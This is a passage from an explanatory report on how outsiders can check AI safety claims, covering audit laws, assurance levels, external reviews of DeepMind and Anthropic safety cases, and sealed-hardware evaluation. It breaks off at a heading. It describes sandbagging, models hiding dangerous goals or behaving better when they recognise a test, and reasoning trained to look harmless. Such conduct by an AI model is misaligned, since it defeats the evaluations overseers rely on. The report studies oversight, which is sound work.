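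In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules rule out the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

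The Illinois audit mostly checks process. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with that framework and the law's other requirements. A developer with lax thresholds could pass. A reader can infer from a clean report that the developer probably followed its framework, but also needs to look at the framework itself.

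The act gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but it lets the developer forbid them to copy documents or take notes. This protects secrets but makes the auditor's work hard to check later. The developer can redact the report before the public and the state receive it, but must justify the redactions. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers.

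California's rules focus more on the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed two laws on 9 September. One, AB 1405, requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may audit an AI system's compliance with state law. According to CalMatters's digest of the bill, auditors could not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the state could investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objects that California is setting up its own regime while national and international standards are still developing.

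The other law, SB 813, has the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The California State Assembly's analysis calls them "super-auditors" that can assess whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. According to the law's text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay the organization assessing it at market rates, and the state can suspend the organization for conflicts of interest or misrepresentation. But the law doesn't require any developer to hire one. Virginia has gone less far, ordering a study of how to license AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

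| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the company |
| Illinois act | The developer, within rules on skill and conflicts | The developer, whatever the result | No routine outside check; the state sees a redacted report |
| California laws | The company, from a state register | Usually the company | A state agency, which can remove auditors |
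| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineers who repeat a sample of measurements |

None of the American arrangements assigns auditors at random, pays them from a common fund or has anyone routinely repeat their tests. California's power to remove auditors comes closest, but the agency can act on a false report only after someone discovers it.

The main proposals in Congress in early December 2026 gave more of the work to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three of them, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so an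 examiner would have less to test against. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies could not choose or dismiss these evaluators, but the evaluators would still depend on company staff to tell them about changes, as the FAA did.

### Whether Gujarat's remedy would work for AI

AI auditors lack the kind of agreed measurement that lets a second engineer check the first one's reading of a chimney's smoke. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about the main risks. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, so a disagreement would not show that either had cheated.

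Much of an AI audit is nonetheless repeatable. A second team can rerun a sample of the tests, confirm that the developer tested the version it released, or interview the same employees again. The obstacle is access rather than measurement, and reviewers of particular AI safety cases have had very uneven access.

The present market may also not provide enough money to keep assessors independent. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in AI assurance in Britain, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Many assessors are small and easily become financially dependent on the AI companies whose products they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. A fund that all developers paid into would reduce this dependence.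 Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its act, so a common audit fund would not need a wholly new way to collect money.

### The case for imperfect certificates

Defenders of certification can accept all of these failures and still prefer a flawed certificate to none. An audit obliges a company to keep records, gives employees an occasion to raise problems, and leaves a signed statement that somebody may have to defend in court. Under SB 813, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide the case, which seems about right. Cooley warns its clients in a briefing that audit reports may become evidence against them in investigations, which should make some of them more careful. It also suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege in audits, and privilege could keep some findings out of court.

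The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped shape the state laws, argues that auditors also have their reputations to protect. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. The risk to their reputations deters auditors when the public can discover a failure and trace it to them. Enron's bankruptcy made the false accounts obvious, but a dangerous AI model might cause no visible harm for years, and the auditor could then say the model had changed since the audit.

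The evidence from Gujarat gives some support to both sides. Plants polluted less when they expected an honest audit, so certification can deter even when the penalties stay the same. Under the usual system, however, a pass carried almost no information, and a regulator who believed it would have stopped worrying about plants that needed attention. The Nimrod's finished safety case similarly made people less likely to look for the danger. An imperfect certificate is better than none only for a relying party that discounts it by roughly the right amount and keeps up its other checks.

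The operator can improve its own certificate with little effort by telling the vendor, before the audit, that an independent laboratory will repeat 30 of the detector's recorded tests, chosen at random. If one in ten of the records were false, and a repeat test always exposed a false record, the laboratory would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The warning might lead the vendor and its auditor to improve the records before anybody repeated a test.

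## What outside reviewers of AI safety cases can see and what they have found

A laboratory can repeat 30 of the fault detector's tests only if the vendor lets it run the detector. Reviewers of the largest AI models have the same problem on a bigger scale, because developers keep much of their evidence private. Some of that evidence could help competitors or criminals.

### Levels of access

Each kind of access lets a reviewer test different claims.

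| What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer can test | What the reviewer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the argument defines its terms and supports its conclusion | Every reported result |
| The model's answers to the reviewer's own prompts | Whether the model shows a dangerous ability in the reviewer's tests | That the company released this version, and that the model did its best |
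| The model's internals, such as its weights | Whether the model has abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal | How the company trained the model and uses it |
| Staff and internal documents | Whether the company follows its procedures and describes its evidence fairly | Whatever the staff leave out |
| Raw data, logs and records of computer use | Whether the company misreported a result or trained a model it didn't disclose | That the logs are complete and genuine |

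Specialists call the second kind of access black-box and full access to the internals white-box, with gray-box in between. Black-box access is much more useful if the reviewer can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Otherwise, a harmless answer may show only that the filter worked, not what would happen if someone got around it.

A reviewer can also draw a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one of its systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might find the company's main product well controlled but never hear about an internal tool with wider permissions. Or the company might connect the audited model to a new tool a week after the audit. The electricity operator should therefore ask whether a reviewer examined the vendor's agent with the permissions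 it will have on the grid.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit supports. They describe their cost estimates as loose.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit usually takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor tests several versions of the model through prompts, reads a limited amount of internal information and interviews a few key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so deliberate concealment would probably succeed. The audit costs about $300,000 to $600,000.

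At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), auditors spend months on the audit and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get gray-box access, samples of training and testing logs, unredacted safety cases and interviews across several departments. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud or problems in areas they didn't sample. An audit at this level costs $1 million or more.

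At AAL-3 (high assurance), auditors work with the company for several years. They have white-box access to every model, monitor the company continuously and may examine anything. They should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. The conclusion still depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

At AAL-4 (very high assurance), auditors assume that the company may be trying hard to deceive them. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, check logs that nobody can alter without leaving traces, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues want this level to be strong enough for a treaty between rival countries, though a completely new method of evasion could still defeat it. They estimate that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would each cost several million dollars a year.

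In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable, and Brundage and colleagues recommended it as the minimum for the most capable AI systems. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and made it the near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed research that might take until 2027 or later.

The scheme's most useful feature is its list of what each level cannot detect. An operator worried about careless testing would gain a lot from an AAL-2 audit, but one that suspects the vendor of lying would gain much less. However, each level combines a length of time, a kind of access and a degree of independence, and the reviews done so far don't fit neatly into any level.

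### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro worked almost entirely from public documents. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building and examining safety cases. (Bloomfield is also a coauthor of the review.) Its aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers therefore search for defeaters and ask whether the developer has answered each one, or has at least assessed and accepted the remaining risk. The main steps were:

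1. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts before hearing anyone else's.
2. The team examined the case's purpose, scope and definitions. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticised each other's work.
3. The team described the system that the case seemed to be about, because DeepMind had not published a description.
4. For each main claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.
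5. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model.

The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias towards confirming its own case. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

The reviewers first found that DeepMind's paper sets no threshold for "severe harm", even though its main claim is that the model could not cause such harm. Another DeepMind paper describes it as significant harm to humanity and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident. A regulator with a lower threshold would need a different argument.

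The scope was also unclear. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and it didn't make clear whether "the model" included the tools and memory that an AI agent uses. The reviewers described the system as having 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable sign that it had expired. Meanwhile, the model's developers were presumably trying to improve abilities such as planning, which make a model more useful but also weaken the case.

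The most serious objection was to the central premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI model would need the stealth of a very skilled human to cause such harm. DeepMind said "threat modelling and examples" supported the premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. As counterexamples, they cited the Knight Capital loss and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and nobody was hiding anything in either case. The comparison with employees is also weak because AI models work faster than people and many copies can make the same mistake at once.

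The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked strong stealth abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The review shows that DeepMind's published argument does not support its conclusion, and any reader can check this against the paper. It does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. It also does not establish that DeepMind reported its results correctly, although DeepMind released the tests, so others could run them. DeepMind could fairly object that the reviewers held what may have been a research exercise to the standard for a deployment decision. The reviewers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the case was a research exercise or was meant to support deployment,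 and they say the gaps reflect the state of the field. Anyone who wants to base a decision on the case still needs the stricter standard.

Such a review might take less than four person-months. The reviewers' combined notes from their first reading already contained many of the later findings, and reviewers more experienced in AI and safety work noticed more. The team also thought that with closer contact it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. An operator could probably get much of the benefit by having three or four experienced people read a safety case separately and compare notes.

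### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had far more access to Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of the company's test data, and agreed that the risk was very low (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

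Their most important discovery came from a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. Claude models write out their reasoning before answering, and Anthropic monitors them partly by reading it. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to make its reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first indicated that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Repeating Anthropic's tests would not have revealed this, because it concerned how the company had trained the model.

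METR still had to take much on trust. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model or publish the company's answers to its list. It wanted to check those answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had managed to interview only one. If one in five employees with relevant knowledge would have contradicted the company, a single interview had only about a 20% chance of reaching one of them.

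METR mainly disagreed about how much the tests could detect. It thought the model might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything down. METR raised a similar doubt in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic showed the reviewers five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

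Another review shows why a reader needs more than the reviewer's verdict. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five participants first gave answers other than no, and Anthropic contacted them afterwards. Four changed their answers, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

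METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and the months of public use. Someone who heard just that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that it had judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

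Anthropic could veto the publication of both 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6. A veto matters even if the developer never uses it, because readers can't tell whether the published reviews are a favourable selection. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto that review too. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic removed nothing from their text.

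### More access and more redactions

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to close the gap between what it and evaluators knew about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

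In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, that it included about 15 interviews, and that Anthropic did not pay for it. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

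But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts therefore can't say whether they would have interpreted it differently.

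The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but readers could not have known from it how close the figure was to 2.

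METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. The reviewers also thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

METR now has roughly the access that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, at least to documents and interviews. In the March review, redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions, so outsiders could follow most of the reasoning, but by November they had to take much more on METR's word. Reviewers of DeepMind's case saw much less than METR did, but readers can check nearly all of those reviewers' findings.

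### Running a test in sealed hardware

Some of this conflict between secrecy and checking has a technical solution. Suppose a developer won't reveal its model and an evaluator won't reveal its test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. They can run the test inside an enclave, a sealed area of a computer's memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A typical procedure is:

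1. Both parties read the test program and agree on it.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and calculates a fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. Both parties check the signature and confirm that the fingerprint matches the agreed program.
4. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
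5. The program runs the test and releases only the score, with a signed record that links it to fingerprints of the model and the questions.

The signed statement is an attestation of the kind Birkholz and colleagues describe for deciding whether to deal with another machine. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried mutually protected evaluations in enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, using software called PySyft. As of January 2026, they had tested only small systems that were not in commercial use.

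The extra computation is fairly small. In "Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU" (2024), Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protection slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%. Preparing a program that both parties accept is probably a bigger burden.

The trusted base includes the chip, its manufacturer and the test program. In "TEE.fail" (2025), Jalen Chuang and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker can use such keys to forge attestations. An AI developer that runs the test in its own data centre has physical access, so an evaluator who doubts the developer's honesty should insist on a data centre that neither party controls.

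### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Tobin South and colleagues described how to use such proofs to verify test scores in "Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs" (2024). The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model on the test questions and produces a proof that the committed weights gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's hardware, but they still have to trust the cryptography and the software that translates the model into a form suitable for proof.

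These proofs take much more computation than an enclave does. In "zkLLM" (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced a proof for a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and checking the proof took only seconds. At that speed, a test with 1,000 questions and one run per question would take one machine about ten days to prove. Leading models are far larger, and a test of an AI agent can involve many long runs. The method also replaces the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the proof is about a slightly different model from the one customers use.

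Both methods can show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the company uses the same model in its product. South and colleagues suggest that customers could ask for a proof with each answer, which would link the product to the tested model but multiply the cost. A fingerprint also can't show whether the developer obtained the questions in advance and trained the model on them. If a model recognises the test and behaves unusually well, its score will be misleading even though the proof is valid.

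Above all, someone still has to show that the test measures safety. DeepMind's reviewers objected that its scores revealed little about the model in real use. They did not dispute the scores themselves, so proving every score correct would not have answered the objection. Most of METR's objections were also about what the evidence meant. The clearest case of misreporting METR found was the missing survey answer, which a chip could not have attested because it was a person's opinion.

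The electricity operator could still benefit from an enclave. The laboratory could choose its 30 cases and run the detector on them without seeing the vendor's weights, and the vendor would not see the cases in advance. The detector is probably small enough for zero-knowledge proofs as well, though the language model in the agent is not. The operator's engineers would then have to judge whether the 30 cases resemble the faults on their grid.

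## How a non-expert can judge a verifier

Suppose the laboratory reruns the 30 cases and reports that the fault detector misses more faults than the vendor's auditor found. The auditor replies that the laboratory set the detector up wrongly. The operator can't do either party's work, so it needs some other way to choose between them. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts to believe, and identified five sources of evidence:

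1. the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other;
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

The same evidence helps with a verifier that nobody has disputed.

| Evidence | A program, such as a proof checker | An audit firm | A research group |
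|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | A counterexample or certificate that others can check | The reasons in its report and its replies to challenges | Its paper and its replies to critics |
| Agreement | Other programs give the same verdict | A second firm reaches the same finding | Other groups confirm the result |
| Credentials | Competition results, and which specialists use it | Accreditation and staff qualifications | Degrees, posts, publications and prizes |
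| Interests | Who built it and who pays them | Who chose the firm and who pays it | Funders, employers and the wish for a discovery |
| Track record | Known false verdicts, and how hard people have looked for more | Systems it passed that later failed | Retractions, corrections and failed replications |

### How the evidence can mislead

Goldman separated statements that a layperson can assess from those that only an expert can. If the auditor says that the laboratory tested an old version of the detector, and the laboratory shows that its copy matches the installed one, the operator can see, without following the statistics, that the laboratory has answered the objection. When two experts disagree, Goldman thought that the one who keeps rebutting the other's objections is probably better informed, but he was wary of quick, smooth replies, which may only show skill in debate.

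Mathematics can impress people who can't read it. In "The nonsense math effect" (2012), Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees summaries of two studies, one of which included an irrelevant equation. On average, people rated the research higher when it came with the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. A page of formulas in a safety case may well have the same effect on a board of lawyers and accountants.

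Credentials are easy to check, but they are evidence that an expert is knowledgeable, not that the expert is unbiased. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments. That is a good reason to be cautious about an expert's forecast of how often the detector will fail over ten years, but it hardly applies to an expert's judgment of a step in a proof, which a novice couldn't judge at all.

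The Gujarat experiment showed how badly an auditor's interests can distort its reports. But a reader who dismisses every interested party may have nobody left to ask, because the people who know a system best usually built it or sell services for it. It is more useful to work out which conclusion each party would benefit from. A vendor that reports a weakness in its own detector is easier to believe than one that reports a strength.

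Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes an objection, raised by both Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen, to judging experts by their track records. To check whether an expert has usually been right, a person needs some other way of knowing the answers, and anyone who has that hardly needs the expert. Goldman's answer was that some expert claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can work out the date of an eclipse far in advance, but anyone can see whether it happens on that day.

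Safety verifiers rarely face such a clear test. If 5% of the systems an auditor passes later fail seriously, the auditor still has about a 36% chance of a clean record after 20 systems (0.95²⁰). A program's record also depends on how hard people have tried to break the program, and the record may not carry over to a new version. Lean's users discovered this when soundness bugs appeared in Lean 4.

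### How much agreement is worth when experts copy one another

Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Once a layperson knows the guru's opinion, the followers' opinions add no evidence, because they would have agreed whether or not the guru was right. An additional expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false.

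Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not always true, because a copier can add something, for example by choosing carefully whom to copy. If an experienced engineer always adopts one particular auditor's opinion, that suggests the auditor is good, although an operator that already knows the auditor's record learns little from it. Worsnip reports a different objection from Jennifer Lackey, that real experts are hardly ever pure copiers. They check some of each other's work and decide what to pass on, so their agreement always adds a little.

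How little depends on the amount of copying. Suppose that each expert, judging alone, endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and that the operator starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false. One endorsement raises its confidence to 90%. The effect of a second endorsement is as follows:

| How the second expert works | The operator's confidence after both |
|---|---|
| Always judges alone | 98.8% |
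| Copies the first expert half the time | 94.0% |
| Copies nine times in ten | 90.7% |
| Always copies | 90.0% |

Lackey is right that some independence is better than none, but with heavy copying the gain is too small to affect most decisions. The operator should ask each expert what they looked at. An expert who started from the detector's raw test records counts for much more than one who started from the auditor's summary. If the verifiers are programs, the operator should ask whether they share code, such as the library that led two neural network verifiers to the same false proofs.

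### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson, in "Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony" (2011), argued that an ordinary person with access to the web can judge who is trustworthy on a subject like climate change. Her criteria cover four things:

- *Expertise.* Scientists from other fields rank above laypeople, people trained in the field rank higher, and active researchers whose peers cite and honour them rank highest.
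- *Honesty.* Warning signs include conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective quotation and misrepresenting opponents.
- *Responsibility to evidence.* A responsible expert submits work to other experts and answers their criticism. An irresponsible one repeats a claim after others have refuted it.
- *Consensus.* Surveys of researchers and statements by scientific bodies show whether the most expert people agree.

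How experts respond to criticism is a useful addition to Goldman's list. Kapranov and Voevodsky would have ranked at the top for expertise, but they never answered Simpson's disproof in print, and a layperson could have noticed that. Lean's developers did better, quickly fixing the Collatz flaw and publishing an account of what went wrong.

The criteria suit a field with thousands of researchers and a settled opinion, but hardly anybody has examined one vendor's fault detector, so there is no consensus about it. Worsnip also notes that Anderson's criteria largely measure status, so they won't persuade anyone who thinks the institutions that award status are biased. He suggests treating people with expert status as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable, but an operator that lets the vendor pick the expert already has a reason for doubt.

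Other critics doubt that laypeople can do this at all. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that the proposed solutions don't reliably lead a person to a better justified judgment when experts disagree. Like Hardwig, Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that a layperson should suspend judgment while experts in the same field disagree about a question. Watson adds that the layperson should not turn to other laypeople to decide between the experts.

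The experimental evidence is mixed. In "Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus" (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans descriptions of fictional scientists with excellent credentials and varied the scientists' opinions on issues such as climate change. People were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert if the scientist's opinion fitted their cultural values. Similarly, a manager who has already promised the board an AI agent may be more likely to trust an auditor who says the agent is safe.

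Training seems to help, however. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites for "Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise" (2019). The historians and students often stayed on a site and were misled by its official-looking name or logo. The fact-checkers soon left it to see what others said about the organisation behind it, and they reached better conclusions faster. The historians were more learned than the fact-checkers, so the difference was probably in method. An operator could teach its staff that method and have them write down what would count against an auditor before they learn the auditor's verdict.

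### The subject knowledge a relying party needs

A person can learn to discuss a field competently without being able to work in it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise. Collins, a sociologist who had spent decades among physicists studying gravitational waves, tested himself in 2006. He and a physicist answered the same seven technical questions, and nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins's.

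The operator needs far less than this. Someone on its staff should understand what the claim says, what would make it false and who works on such questions. That probably takes an engineer a few weeks for each subject, and is enough to ask an expert:

- What exactly did you establish, and about which version?
- What would you have seen if the claim were false?
- What did you not examine?
- Who else has examined it, and did they start from the evidence or from your report?
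- At what size, speed or cost does the result begin to matter?

The engineer may still find an expert's answer too technical to assess, but can learn something from a refusal to answer or from an answer that contradicts another expert's. A few weeks' study may also make the engineer overconfident. Worsnip suggests that below some threshold of competence, a person who adds their own judgment to the experts' is likely to make matters worse. The engineer should therefore use the new knowledge mainly to find questions and to recognise when nobody has answered them.

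Two announcements about cryptography in late 2026 show how far these methods take an outsider.

### The lattice results of 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, so the US standards agency NIST chose them as the basis for two encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper described a new quantum attack and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. An internal version of Claude found the results. For two weeks before the papers came out, people on social media had been falsely claiming that somebody had broken RSA, an older and widely used encryption method.

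The question about size turns out to be the important one. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack takes roughly

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

steps, where *n* is the size of each component of the lattice, *k* is the number of components, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers.) For a fixed *k*, the cost grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. But the NIST standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher levels of security by increasing *k*, which is in the exponent.

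The formula leaves out constants, so it can't give the actual number of steps, but it shows how much *k* matters. With logarithms to base 2, it gives 2⁶⁴ steps if poly(*k*) is 1, and 2¹⁰²⁴ if it is 16. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who thought the practical effect might depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the dependence on *k*.

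The panel has excellent credentials, with 21 listed members who include several of the leading specialists in lattice cryptography. The independence of the panel, CIRG, is less clear. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group but said it was not an Anthropic group. The group's website did not explain how it chose what to review or how it would publish its findings. Anthropic had shared the results with several members on 16 November, so the company decided when the review began.

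One member of CIRG, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both standards and presumably wants them to survive. But CIRG urged NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics and said it expected the attack to improve soon, and neither statement helps the present standards. Anthropic had the opposite interest, in making its discovery sound important, but it wrote in its own paper that the attack is not practical against ML-KEM or ML-DSA as people use them, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

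A reader of the news could have counted at least seven sources of reassurance, but they overlapped:

- Anthropic and CIRG both said that the attack was impractical.
- Yael Tauman Kalai, whom Constantin (2026) cites in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* alongside an unnamed US government source, is a member of CIRG.
- Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, explained the mathematics separately but relied partly on Anthropic's paper.
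- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.
- NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, but gave no reasons, and the standards are its own.

The machine-checked proofs may not match every claim in the papers, and Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) links to Anthropic's list of the differences. CIRG calls the attack a "claim" and doesn't say that its members checked the proofs. It also used AI models to help make its cost estimate, and the Lean proofs don't confirm that estimate.

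On 3 December, an outsider could still have been confident that the published attack posed no practical threat to the two standards. The reasons were public, and any cryptographer who found a practical version would have become famous. The outsider had somewhat weaker grounds for believing every claim in the papers, and little idea whether the standards would still look safe in a year. Ryan expected experts to need weeks or months to work out the consequences.

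### The withheld weaknesses of 5 December

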